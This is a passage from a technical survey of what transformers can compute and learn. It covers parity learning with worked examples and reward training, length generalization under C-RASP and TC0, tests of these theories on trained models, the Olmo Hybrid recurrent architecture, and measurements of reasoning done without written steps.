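One possible repair is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes data as hard as the strings in the proof. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for long calculations. The task may become much easier if the data include what they write down. Without those notes, it may be hard for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key.

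Guerzhoy's objection succeeds. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no efficient method can learn from every source of data that a short program could explain. Like Joshi and colleagues' theorem, this is a worst-case result. To reach the conclusion about human intelligence, someone would have to describe the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and prove that this particular distribution is hard to learn. The objection does not show that human-like intelligence is learnable, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it is.

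### When worked examples are rare

Ordinary text mixes some worked reasoning, such as textbook solutions and forum explanations, with many answers that have no explanation. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple version of this mixture. Each training text starts with d random bits. With probability p, the running parity follows, one token for each bit; otherwise, only the final parity follows. Both kinds of text finish with an end marker.

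Next-token training learns the long form quickly because each step is easy. It makes no progress on the short form, which requires computing the parity of all d bits at once. (The subset is known here, so the argument about hidden subsets does not apply directly, but researchers believe that gradient training still needs exponentially many examples.) The trained network produces the two forms in the same proportions as its data. If it samples its tokens at random, it writes a correct long answer with probability p and otherwise guesses, so its accuracy is p + (1 − p)/2, or 62.5% for p = 25%.

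If the network always takes the most probable token, its accuracy is only 50%. With p = 25%, the choices are as follows:

- **First token.** All long texts begin with the first input bit, since that is the running parity after one bit. So do half of the short ones, by coincidence. Together they make up 25% + 37.5% = 62.5% of all texts, so the network copies the first bit.
- **Second token.** Among the texts that begin this way, the short ones outnumber the long ones by 37.5 to 25. The most probable next token is therefore the end marker, and the network stops.

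Its answer is the first input bit, which is right half the time. The network continues only if p is greater than (1 − p)/2, which means p is above one third. In experiments, transformers switched at about the same value. With 50 bits and p = 25%, they were still no more accurate than guessing after 12.8 million training texts. With 11 or 12 bits, next-token training alone eventually succeeded.

Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning, in which the network writes its own answers and training reinforces the correct ones. Accuracy rose from 50% to 100% after relatively few examples, and the answers grew from one token to 50. Rewarding only the final answer was enough, although one of the methods became unstable with that reward if the answers were sampled too randomly.

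The mechanism is easiest to see in a method called STaR, which discards wrong answers and continues next-token training on the rest. Long answers are almost always correct, while half of the short ones are wrong. Each round therefore removes half of the short answers and keeps the long ones, which doubles the odds of a long answer, p/(1 − p). Starting from 1%, the share of long answers rises like this:

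| Round | Share of long answers | Accuracy when taking the most probable token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 50% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 13.9% | 50% |
| 5 | 24.4% | 50% |
| 6 | 39.3% | 100% |

Even if only one text in a million is long, 19 rounds are enough. But the network first has to learn the long form from those rare texts, and in each round it has to write enough answers for some long ones to appear. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the total number of training steps is polynomial in d and 1/p. This guarantees efficient training if long examples become rarer as a power of d, but not if they become exponentially rare. The theorem covers a series of linear predictors, with a reward that checks every token of the answer. The experiments include rewards that check only the final token, which the theorem does not cover.

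This experiment gives a new explanation for why reasoning models write longer answers as reward training continues. The network could learn only the long form, so long answers earn the reward more often and the answers grow. The explanation suggested in the earlier sections, that a single forward pass cannot express the solution, does not apply here because a small transformer can express parity without any steps.

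### Searching for the missing steps

Even a complete textbook solution leaves out the failed attempts that came before it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of proving that no positive whole numbers a, b and c without common factors satisfy a² + b² = 6c². One might first compare the sizes of the two sides, which leads nowhere if c is the smallest number. One might then compare remainders after division by 2, but both sides can be even. Comparing remainders after division by 3 gives a proof. A square leaves remainder 0 or 1, and a and b are not both multiples of 3, so a² + b² leaves 1 or 2, while 6c² leaves 0.

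When the solver chooses a divisor, the text so far does not determine the next step. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore reject the assumption, made in most of the last section's theorems, that one rule determines every token. They also show that one hard step can make an otherwise easy chain fail. In their example, the first intermediate token is the parity of the bits at n hidden positions out of 2n, and each later token combines the previous one with one more input bit. A network trained on complete chains learns to predict every token except the first, which it has to guess. When it generates a chain by itself, a wrong guess makes every later token wrong, so it fails about half the time.

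The later steps happen to cancel most of the bits, so the final answer depends on only four of them. The network could learn this four-bit rule and ignore the chain, but it learns to use the previous token instead, because that is simpler and the previous token is always correct during training. The same kind of shortcut caused the failure on the path-star problem.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a method called the Diligent Learner, which tries a step, continues, and goes back if the attempt fails. It needs a validator that can check a finished solution, and it makes two assumptions. First, from any correct partial solution, the model can learn to propose a correct next step with at least some fixed probability γ. Second, after an attempt has failed, the model can learn to identify the last point at which its partial solution was correct.

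Suppose γ is 50% and a solution has 20 steps. A model that writes complete solutions without going back succeeds about once in a million attempts. With backtracking, it makes an average of one wrong choice per step, or 20 in total. If it abandons each failed attempt after at most 20 further steps, it wastes no more than about 400 steps. In the parity example, the model guesses the first token and goes back to try the other value if the validator rejects the result.

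The search is efficient only if γ does not become very small on long problems. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"*, measured γ on a task in which models reconstruct a circuit and each step is harder than the last. γ fell steeply with depth for small models, while frontier models were partly robust to this decline. The second assumption requires examples of failed attempts. Published text seldom contains them, but a model can generate them. In the training method described in *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), a validator labels the model's own attempts, and both successes and failures become training examples, with explicit instructions to backtrack.

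### Does reward training add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reward training gives a model new abilities or only brings out those it already has. In the parity experiment, it makes an existing ability reliable. With p = 25%, the network writes the full correct chain in a quarter of its samples before it receives any reward, and ten samples include at least one such chain 94% of the time.

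Experiments on multiplication also show that reward training works only if the network has already learned to write out some calculations. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of worked calculations and bare answers. With five-digit numbers and 25% worked calculations, accuracy was near zero before reward training when the network chose the most probable token at each step, but it rose rapidly once reward training began. With seven-digit numbers and 10% worked calculations, the network never learned to write out the calculation, and reward training failed.

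But the difference between adding an ability and bringing one out is partly a matter of degree. If a model writes a correct solution once in a million attempts, a user would say that it can't solve the problem. If the model later becomes reliable on that problem, it has gained an ability in practice, even though it already gave the solution some probability.

In some results, models also go beyond the worked examples in their final training data. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, only 5% of which came with worked solutions. Reward training soon made it as accurate as a model trained on worked solutions to all of them. It kept improving, and its answers grew longer and stopped resembling the examples. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that it was drawing on text from its original training, so the result does not settle the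 dispute either. For backtracking, *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a provable advantage of reward training over imitating examples.

Reward training could add more if it starts with short problems and moves on to longer ones. Suppose a model gets each step right half the time. It solves a five-step problem once in 32 attempts, often enough to learn from its successes, but it solves a 20-step problem only about once in a million. If practice on short problems raises its success rate to 95% per step, and it keeps that rate on longer ones, it will solve 20-step problems about 36% of the time and can learn from those successes too. This approach depends on whether skills learned on short problems carry over to longer ones.

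## Does a learned procedure carry over to longer problems?

The theorems on worked examples assume that a model is used on the same mixture of problems it was trained on, with chains of the same length. They therefore don't guarantee length generalization, which is success on problems longer than those in training. Suppose one rule writes the correct running parity of any string, and another does the same for the first 30 bits but writes 0 from then on. Both rules fit every training chain for strings of up to 30 bits, so more of this data can't show which rule is correct. Whether a trained network stays correct past bit 30 depends on which of the rules that fit the data training produces.

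### Programs that only count

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies this question with a small programming language called C-RASP. At each position in a text, a C-RASP program can check which token is there, count the positions so far that meet a condition, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the results with AND and NOT. It can also look back a fixed number of tokens and use repeating patterns such as odd and even positions, but it cannot jump to an arbitrary earlier position.

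Majority takes one comparison, between the number of ones and the number of zeros. Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program computes parity in one step. With a chain of thought it becomes possible, and Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, give a short program. It writes E for even and O for odd:

- If there is no E or O yet, write E.
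- If the number of E's and O's is at most the number of ones in the input, write the letter that was not written last.
- If there is one more letter than there are ones, write a separator, repeat the last letter as the answer and stop.

The input 1101 contains three ones:

| Letters so far | Comparison | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| none | | E |
| E | 1 is at most 3 | O |
| E O | 2 is at most 3 | E |
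| E O E | 3 is at most 3 | O |
| E O E O | 4 is one more than 3 | separator |

The answer is O. Unlike the running parity, this chain skips the zeros, and the program never has to find a particular input bit.

### An idealized learner

Huang and colleagues connect C-RASP to transformers through an idealized learner. For each n, the learner sees the correct output for every input of up to n/2 tokens. It then picks the simplest, or very nearly the simplest, transformer with a window of n tokens that reproduces these outputs exactly. A simple transformer has few layers and heads, low precision, small parameters and little attention that depends only on distance.

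If a C-RASP program solves the task, then beyond some training length the learner's transformers give the correct answer on every input that fits in the window, including inputs twice as long as any in training. The program corresponds to a procedure of fixed complexity, so the learner never has to choose a more complex one. Only finitely many procedures are that simple, and each wrong one fails on some input. Once the training inputs are long enough to include a failure for every wrong procedure, only correct procedures remain.

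Huang and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on 17 tasks that finite automata can do, using inputs of up to 50 tokens, and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the tasks and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalized to the longer inputs on the 13 tasks but not on the other four. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* has since compared the predictions of competing theories on a common set of tasks.

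### Turing complete, or confined to TC0?

For chains of thought, the idealized learner sees every prefix of the correct chains up to some length and must then continue longer chains. Two results about this learner seem to contradict each other.

Jiang and colleagues proved that softmax transformers are Turing complete even with this requirement, which the earlier universality proofs did not impose. Their first theorem covers three cases: strings of a single letter, strings whose letters come in a fixed order (such as aaabb), and problems where the order of the letters does not affect the answer. The transformer simulates a counter machine, which has a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Such machines can compute everything a Turing machine can, though often much more slowly. Each token of the chain records one step, and a counter's current value is its starting value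 plus all the recorded changes. To find the parity of 1101, the machine starts with the number of ones, 3, and subtracts 2 until the result is no longer positive. It goes to 1 and then stops at −1 rather than 0, so the number of ones is odd.

Kraus and colleagues proved in April 2026 that any yes/no problem a C-RASP program can solve with a chain of thought is in TC0, however long the chain is. Their theorem assumes a fixed vocabulary and either no position encoding or a learned vector for each position. They expect it to hold as well for the rotary encodings common in language models.

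The proof relies on the fact that the program can use only some counts and the last few tokens once the input ends. With five counts, a 100-bit input allows at most 101⁵ combinations, or about ten billion. In general, the number of combinations is polynomial in the input length, and the combination determines the entire chain. A constant-depth circuit with majority gates can therefore compute the counts and look up the final answer in a table, however long the chain is.

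By the same argument, the running parity is a bad format for this learner. It reveals every input bit, so 100-bit inputs produce 2¹⁰⁰ different chains, far more than ten billion. The chain of E's and O's has only 101 versions for such inputs, one for each possible number of ones.

### Why both theorems hold

The table in this proof has to exist, but it need not be computable. Merrill and Sabharwal's bound on a single forward pass covers only circuits that a simple machine can generate. Without that condition, TC0 is a larger class that contains every problem about strings of a single repeated letter, even undecidable ones, because there is only one such string of each length and the circuit for that length can store its answer.

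It also contains the other problems in Jiang and colleagues' first theorem, so the two theorems are compatible. If the order of the letters is fixed or irrelevant, the answer depends only on how many of each letter there are, so a circuit can count them and look up the answer in a table. A constant-depth circuit can also check that the letters are in the required order.

Jiang and colleagues prove that C-RASP with a chain of thought is not Turing complete for arbitrary strings. For example, it cannot recognize palindromes. A 100-bit string has 2⁵⁰ possible first halves, and for long enough strings, two different first halves must leave the program with the same counts and recent tokens. If both are followed by the mirror image of one of them, the program gives the same answer for both strings, but only one is a palindrome.

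They restore Turing completeness by adding a position encoding that is neither local nor periodic, so Kraus and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover it. The encoding writes a position's number in binary and drops everything up to and including the first 0. If the nth remaining digit is 1, it marks position n of the text. For example, 22 is 10110 in binary, which leaves 110 and so marks positions 1 and 2. On the input aab, the a's are in positions 1 and 2, so the transformer writes filler tokens until the text is 22 tokens long. It then continues to 49 tokens for the b in position 3, because 49 is 110001 in binary, which leaves 001. A counter machine can now work with the numbers 22 and 49 instead of the string. The method is impractical because an input of 20 letters needs more than two million tokens before the real computation starts.

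*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) cites the result of Kraus and colleagues as a "CoT Learnability Ceiling", and Kraus and colleagues write that chains of thought lose their added power when length generalization is required. That claim is too broad. This learner can handle parity only with a chain, and on one-letter inputs a chain allows computations of any length, whereas a single forward pass can solve only problems in L. TC0 is not the exact limit either, because it contains palindromes, which this learner cannot handle. If this larger version of TC0 does not contain NC1, the theorem does rule out a fixed-vocabulary chain that tracks five objects through lists of every length, which is exactly the kind of problem that chains of thought were supposed to make solvable.

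### Copying and finding the latest value

The usual simulations of a Turing machine fail to generalize for two reasons, one of which is copying. A transformer can copy a string by finding the last token's earlier occurrence and writing the token that followed it. This works if no token repeats in the original string. In "a b a c", a is followed once by b and once by c, so the last token alone doesn't determine the next one. With a fixed vocabulary, long strings must repeat tokens, and Huang and colleagues proved that the transformers covered by their guarantee cannot copy arbitrary strings. Gan and colleagues' decision trees depend on such copying because they rewrite the whole tape after every step.

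The other obstacle is that the network in Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation must find the most recent symbol written to a cell. Each token records the symbol that the machine wrote, but a count of these symbols ignores their order. Writing x, y, x to a cell gives the same counts as writing x, x, y, but leaves x in the cell instead of y.

Counting additions and removals is enough to tell whether something is present if each one makes a real change. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plan whose steps either add balls of some colour to a bag or remove all balls of that colour. Suppose the bag starts without red balls. If the plan may add red only when there is none and remove it only when there is some, then the bag contains red exactly when there have been more additions of red than removals. If additions can repeat, this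 test fails, because the sequence add, add, remove has one more addition than removals but leaves no red in the bag.

Kraus and colleagues combine this idea with signpost tokens, a separate token for each cell of the tape. The input ab becomes a c₁ b c₂. For each step of the machine, the chain then contains four tokens: the state, the signpost of the current cell, a $ sign and the change. If the symbol stays the same, the fourth token is KEEP. For the earlier machine that checks whether a string has equally many a's and b's, the first three steps are:

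| Step | Tokens written |
|---|---|
| 1 | [find a] c₁ $ [a→x] |
| 2 | [find b] c₂ $ [b→y] |
| 3 | [return] c₁ $ KEEP |

At the third $ sign, the network has to find out what cell 1 contains. It counts the changes recorded with the signpost c₁.

| Symbol | In cell 1 at the start | Changes to it | Changes from it | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b, y or blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

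Only x has a balance of 1, so cell 1 contains x. This method always works because any symbol not currently in the cell has left it as often as it entered. The network then applies the rule for "return" and x, writes KEEP, and moves to the next signpost, c₂.

The proof uses C*-RASP, an extension of C-RASP that Sarrof and colleagues designed for vocabularies that grow with the problem. A C*-RASP program can check whether two signposts match or are neighbours without a separate rule for each one. Kraus and colleagues prove that such programs can simulate every Turing machine and that the idealized learner for growing vocabularies can learn these chains. Simulating 1,000 steps of a one-tape machine takes about 4,000 tokens, plus the output.

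A real model's vocabulary is fixed, but so is its window. Kraus and colleagues point out that N/2 signposts are enough to label the input in a window of N tokens. Their theorem still applies when the cell numbers are written in digits, because the ten digits are also a fixed vocabulary.

### Tests on trained and prompted models

Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million parameters on problems up to length 30 and tested them up to length 60. The problems contained numbered markers. In training, the numbering started at a random point, so even short problems used high numbers, and the longer test problems had no unfamiliar markers.

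On parity, networks that wrote the E and O chain generalized reliably to inputs twice as long as those in training, while networks that wrote the running parity failed. On the five-object task, signposts let the networks handle lists about 1.7 times as long as those in training, and the results improved further when the networks also recorded changes.

In the third task, the networks evaluated logical formulas, and signposts again helped considerably. For "false OR NOT (false AND true)", the annotated input numbers every value and operation and lists which earlier results each operation needs. The chain then gives the results in order: 0 F, 1 F, 2 T, 3 F, 4 T, 5 T. But the annotation also supplies the formula's structure, which the network without signposts has to work out, so the comparison overstates how much labels alone help.

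The results also come from the three runs that did best on a validation set that included longer problems, after Kraus and colleagues tried seven random seeds and three training settings. When they trained on lists of up to 50 swaps, only one of the runs with both signposts and recorded changes generalized. They attribute this to too little training.

Their error analysis is better evidence for the theory, because each remedy reduced the kind of error it was designed for. They used a variant of the object task with many copies of only two objects, so that the same values recur. Signposts greatly reduced copying errors. Wrong updates then became the main problem on long lists, but they stayed rare in networks that recorded changes.

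Jiang and colleagues tested five arithmetic tasks, including recognizing primes and checking products. They trained on inputs of up to 100 tokens and counted an answer as correct only if the whole chain was right. The table gives the range of accuracy across the five tasks.

| Input | Up to 100 tokens | 101–200 | 201–300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers as repeated letters | 99.9–100% | 99.96–100% | 99.7–100% |
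| Binary numbers, special position encoding | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Binary numbers, without that encoding | 64–95% | under 1% | 0% |

The networks in the last row were larger than the others, so their failure was not due to size.

Kraus and colleagues also prompted three existing models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B, with five worked examples each. They used ordinary numbers as signposts and asked 100 questions at each of five lengths from 10 to 30. Signposts generally improved accuracy on formulas and swaps, with the largest gains on the longer problems. In another test, the models read a list of variable assignments and gave the final values without writing steps. All three did much better when comments such as "node_b: 1 -> 0" marked the changes. These comments also repeat the new value and show which variables have changed, so the gain does not prove that the models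 were counting changes.

In *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (November 2026), Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler asked four larger models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.2, to simulate 116 random Turing machines. Accuracy fell as the number of transitions grew, though some models did noticeably better than others. A constant error rate per step would also produce a decline like this, so it doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned a rule that stops working on long problems.

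### What the idealized learner leaves out

The idealized learner sees every input up to its training length. Kraus and colleagues' parity networks trained on two million examples, but there are more than two billion strings of up to 30 bits. The idealized learner also fits its data perfectly and finds a solution close to the simplest one, which gradient training may not do. As in the path-star problem, a network can learn a shortcut even when a simple correct procedure exists.

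Its transformers also differ from real ones in that they multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the text length, so that attention can stay focused on a few tokens in a long text. Qiao and colleagues show that without this scaling, changing one of n tokens changes the output of a fixed transformer with L layers by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n. For tasks such as arithmetic, where one token can change the answer, this leads to the same small margins on long inputs that Hahn found for parity.

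The guarantee also gives no bound on how long the training inputs must be. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) calculated sufficient lengths for some restricted C-RASP programs. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) then proved that no algorithm can calculate them for C-RASP in general, even if the counts are nested only two deep. For any polynomial equation, there is such a program that accepts only strings whose letter counts solve the equation, and at least one string for every solution. To distinguish it from a program that accepts nothing, the learner has to see a string that encodes a solution. An algorithm that calculated a sufficient training length could therefore be used to check all strings up to that length and decide whether the equation has a solution in whole numbers, but no algorithm can decide this for every equation.

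A bound does exist for transformers with a fixed number of bits per number. Training strings whose length is exponential in the program's size are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary.

These bounds may explain an apparent counterexample. For any fixed k, C-RASP can compute parity on strings with at most k ones, so the theory predicts that transformers will generalize on this task. In experiments they fail even at k = 50. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a number of training strings exponential in k is enough for this task. A number polynomial in k is enough for checking whether a string has more than k ones, and networks generalized much better on that task. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the exponential bound is only an upper bound and does not show that the parity task needs that many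 examples.

The negative theorem is equally imprecise about lengths. Kraus and colleagues prove that, for a problem outside TC0, generalization must fail infinitely often for some choice of test lengths, but those lengths may be far longer than the training lengths. Huang and colleagues note that even for tasks their result does not cover, it does not rule out success at twice the training length. A model trained on chains of 10,000 tokens could therefore be right on chains of 20,000.

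## Do trained models succeed and fail where the theorems say?

The theorems describe networks with ideal parameters on inputs of every length. A real model has the parameters that training gave it, and people use it on inputs of limited length. It can therefore fail at tasks that the theorems prove possible, and it can solve practical-sized cases of tasks that they prove impossible in general. Recent experiments show that both happen often.

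### Seven theories and 19 tasks

Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what a transformer can do in one forward pass. For each of 19 tasks, they worked out whether the task is easy or hard under each theory, writing new proofs where earlier papers hadn't settled the question. In six of the theories, "easy" means roughly that one network of fixed size could do the task on inputs of every length. The seventh, sensitivity, is about whether training can find a solution.

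They then trained small four-layer transformers with about three million parameters on inputs of 8 to 256 items, using up to 65,536 examples. They counted a task as easy in practice if at least one network scored 90% at the largest size, on a scale where guessing scores 0. The table shows how many of each theory's predictions matched the results.

| Theory | What it uses as a model of one forward pass | "Hard" predictions that held | "Easy" predictions that held |
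|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Patterns in the order of tokens, without counting | 9 of 11 | 6 of 8 |
| AC0 | Constant-depth circuits without majority gates | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 |
| TC0 | The same circuits with majority gates | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 |
| C-RASP | Programs that only count | 10 of 12 | 6 of 7 |
| MPC (massively parallel computation) | Many machines that exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 |
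| BAPO | A short summary and a few fetched tokens crossing a cut in the text | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 |
| Sensitivity | How often changing one bit changes the answer | 1 of 1 | 5 of 8 |

Of the 40 "hard" predictions, 34 held, but only 47 of the 83 "easy" ones did. One reason is that an "easy" prediction often relies on a network that a theorist built by hand and that training may never produce. Another is that some theories give only an upper limit on what a model can compute. For example, TC0 contains everything a log-precision transformer can compute in one pass, but probably also much that it can't.

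Eleven of the 19 tasks were hard, so calling every task hard would have been right 11 times. The TC0 and MPC theories were right only ten times each. C-RASP did best, with 16.

In a second experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to 32 items and tested them on inputs of up to 256. They tried three network sizes and nine ways of encoding positions. The predictions from C-RASP were correct for 13 of 16 tasks, compared with ten for simply predicting that every task is hard. No single position encoding worked for all the tasks, and none of the theories explains why.

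The third experiment tested five pretrained models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning switched off. They succeeded reliably on only two of 17 tasks, checking whether all bits are 1 and whether a list contains a given link. Predicting failure on every task would therefore have been right 15 times, more often than any of the theories. The pretrained models also failed on long inputs at two tasks that the small networks had learned, finding the majority value and finding the item at a given position. Their architecture cannot explain those failures, so the cause is probably their training data, tokenization or training method. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks on inputs of up to 128 items.

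### Parity: a correct prediction for the wrong reason

Four of the theories predict that parity is hard, and the networks did fail at it, even on 8-bit strings. There are only 256 such strings, so each appeared about 256 times in the 65,536 training examples, yet the five networks got only 50% to 59% of those examples right.

The results on star-free languages, AC0 and C-RASP predict that networks will fail at parity, but they don't explain the failure at 8 bits. They concern whether one network can express parity for every length, and a network with three million parameters has ample room to store the answers for all 256 strings of 8 bits.

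Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin's 2024 sensitivity theory is about training. A function's sensitivity is the number of bits in a random input that would, on average, change the answer if flipped individually. For strings of 100 bits, it is 100 for parity and about 8 for majority. Hahn and Rofin showed that a network that computes a highly sensitive function is also highly sensitive to changes in its own parameters. A small change to the parameters ruins the solution, so good solutions are isolated points surrounded by high error. Gradient training finds solutions by making small improvements, and few are available near such points.

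This fits the networks' failure on parity and their success on the parity of two or three fixed positions, where at most three bits matter. But it does not explain why they failed when each question named the two or three positions to use, a task whose sensitivity was still low.

The networks also failed to learn a simple lookup: checking whether a list of links contains a given link. Altabaa and colleagues put the question before the list and labelled every link in the training data as a match or not. The networks then learned the task at every size except 128, where the best one just missed the threshold. As with worked examples, feedback on each small step made the task learnable.

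### A lookup that counting misses

The other informative case is a task called k-hop induction. Starting from the last symbol of a string, the network finds the most recent earlier occurrence of that symbol and moves to the symbol after it. It does this k times and outputs the symbol it reaches. In the string b d a b c a, the last symbol is a, and the earlier a is in position 3, so the first hop leads to the b in position 4. The earlier b is in position 1, so the second hop leads to the d in position 2.

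C-RASP is the only theory under which even one hop is hard. It models attention as counting, and a count cannot select a particular earlier symbol based on the current one. Real attention can, because it compares queries with keys. Networks of every size learned one hop. In the second experiment, 5 of the 27 combinations of network size and position encoding also produced a network that handled inputs eight times as long as those in training. This is consistent with the theorem on C-RASP and length generalization, which guarantees success on tasks that have a C-RASP program but does not rule it out on others.

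Altabaa and colleagues also proved that looking up items by counting alone requires large programs. To look up one of 2^m stored items, a single attention head needs a width proportional to m, while a C-RASP program needs a size that grows at least as fast as 2^m/m. Going from a thousand items to a million doubles the width of the head but makes this lower bound on program size about 500 times as large.

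With two hops, the networks succeeded only on strings of 8 symbols, and with three they never succeeded. Of the theories that cover the task, only C-RASP correctly predicts that these cases are hard. But it does so because it rules out every hop, including the first, which the networks could learn. The networks seem to have trouble learning to combine lookups that they can learn separately.

### Adding recurrent layers

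Theories of expressive power can also guide model design. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, April 2026) describes a language model that combines attention with recurrent layers. A recurrent layer keeps a table of numbers, called its state, and updates it at each token.

The layer they chose, Gated DeltaNet, can carry out swaps. Leaving out some details, it multiplies its state at each token by the matrix I − 2βkkᵀ, where the token determines the vector k and a number β between 0 and 1. For k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 1, the matrix is

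(0 1; 1 0),

which exchanges two entries of the state. Without the factor 2, it would be (½ ½; ½ ½), which replaces both entries with their average and so loses track of which was which.

Because every update is a matrix multiplication, a computer can combine the updates in pairs, as with the list of swaps earlier, and process long texts in parallel. But the state has a fixed size, so it can't store arbitrarily long lists. Attention has the opposite strengths. It can look up any item in the text but probably can't track five objects through arbitrarily long lists of swaps.

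Some tasks require both recurrence and attention. Suppose a program contains a long list of bits and five variables that point to places in it. Many lines then swap the variables' values, and the last line asks for the bit that the first variable points to. Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid network can express this task for every length. A purely recurrent network can't, and neither can a transformer if TC0 and NC1 differ. In small experiments, the hybrid stayed almost perfect with 128 swaps and 128 bits, while the recurrent network and the transformer got worse as the problems grew.

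They then built a version of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter transformer from the Allen Institute for AI, with Gated DeltaNet in place of three quarters of the attention layers. They kept the training as similar as they could, using up to 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with 49% fewer. It reduced computation by about the same percentages.

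After a second stage of training, the hybrid did better in all the main areas of evaluation. After training on long reasoning texts, it fell slightly behind on competition mathematics, scoring 55.2% against 57.6% on the 2025 AIME. Merrill and colleagues think that reasoning data and software settings adapted to the hybrid could close the gap.

They also trained matched models with 60 million to about 1 billion parameters and fitted a standard formula for the loss,

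L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the data coefficient B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. If the other terms are equal, the transformer needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as many tokens to reach the same loss. A more flexible fit projects a factor of 1.3 for models with 1 billion parameters and 1.9 for models with 70 billion, though the second figure extrapolates far beyond the models in the study.

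### Why would expressive power save training data?

Few MMLU questions involve tracking swaps, so it isn't obvious why a network that can track them should learn everything else faster. Merrill and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a 2023 model of scaling by Eric Michaud and colleagues. In that model, predicting text consists of many separate small tasks, a few common and most rare. A network learns a task once it has seen enough relevant tokens, and the total loss falls smoothly because there are so many tasks.

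Merrill and colleagues add that an architecture can express only some of these tasks. For the others, the network has to learn something like a lookup table of common cases, which takes more examples. A more expressive architecture needs this for fewer tasks, so B is lower, while the exponent stays the same.

For example, suppose the hybrid can express every task, while the transformer cannot express 8% of them and needs 100 times as many examples for each of those. The transformer's B is then higher by a factor of 0.92 + 0.08 × 100^0.22, or about 1.14, close to the factor of 1.13 between the fitted values. The 8% and the 100 are made up to match that factor. Nobody has counted the tasks in real text or measured how many a transformer cannot express.

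The comparison of different recurrent layers gives mixed support. The table shows results averaged over mathematics, code and question answering for the largest models compared, which differ somewhat in size. Lower is better.

| Model | Bits per byte of text |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.682 |
| Hybrid with Mamba-2, a recurrent layer that cannot carry out swaps | 0.698 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | 0.669 |
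| The same hybrid without the factor 2 | 0.667 |

The Mamba-2 result fits the explanation, because Mamba-2 layers stay within TC0. The last row doesn't fit, because leaving out the factor 2 made almost no difference in language modelling. Leaving it out removes the ability to swap, which was the reason for the design, and it badly hurt swap tracking in the small experiments.

Merrill and colleagues acknowledge this and mention more stable training as another possible cause of the gain. They also note that the layer without the factor 2 might still solve some problems that transformers cannot, which is an open question. The savings are well supported, since they appear in both the large training run and the matched small models, but it is still a hypothesis that they come from greater expressive power.

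Whatever its cause, the gain matters for how widely the theorems apply, because Merrill and Sabharwal proved the TC0 bound for transformers. The bound does not automatically cover models that mix attention with recurrent layers of this family. Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear also use such a mix, though without the factor 2.

### Answering without written steps

Language models can normally write out their reasoning. To find out how much they can do without writing it out, researchers make them answer immediately. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests models this way on 43 benchmarks. It measures each model's time horizon, the time that people typically need for tasks that the model gets right half the time.

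This horizon has doubled about once a year, with doubling times ranging from 246 to 387 days depending on the subject. An earlier study found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models may write out their reasoning. Over two years, that faster rate gives a sixteenfold increase, compared with fourfold for doubling once a year. Redwood Research reports that the two trends separated after GPT-4 and attributes most of the progress since then to written reasoning. Some of the benchmark questions test factual recall, so the measured trend partly reflects what models have memorized.

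Models have also begun to benefit from filler tokens. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with them, but warned that this might not hold for larger models. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of fairly easy competition problems right without filler and 51% with filler such as a count from 1 to 300. The gain does not seem to come from the wording of the prompt, because the score was still 50.4% without the sentence that explained the filler.

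*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models compute something at these positions. The researchers tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. When they moved the vectors a model had stored at the filler positions for one question into its run on another, the answers switched too.

This agrees with the theorems on padding, in which filler tokens allow more parallel work but not a longer chain of dependent steps.

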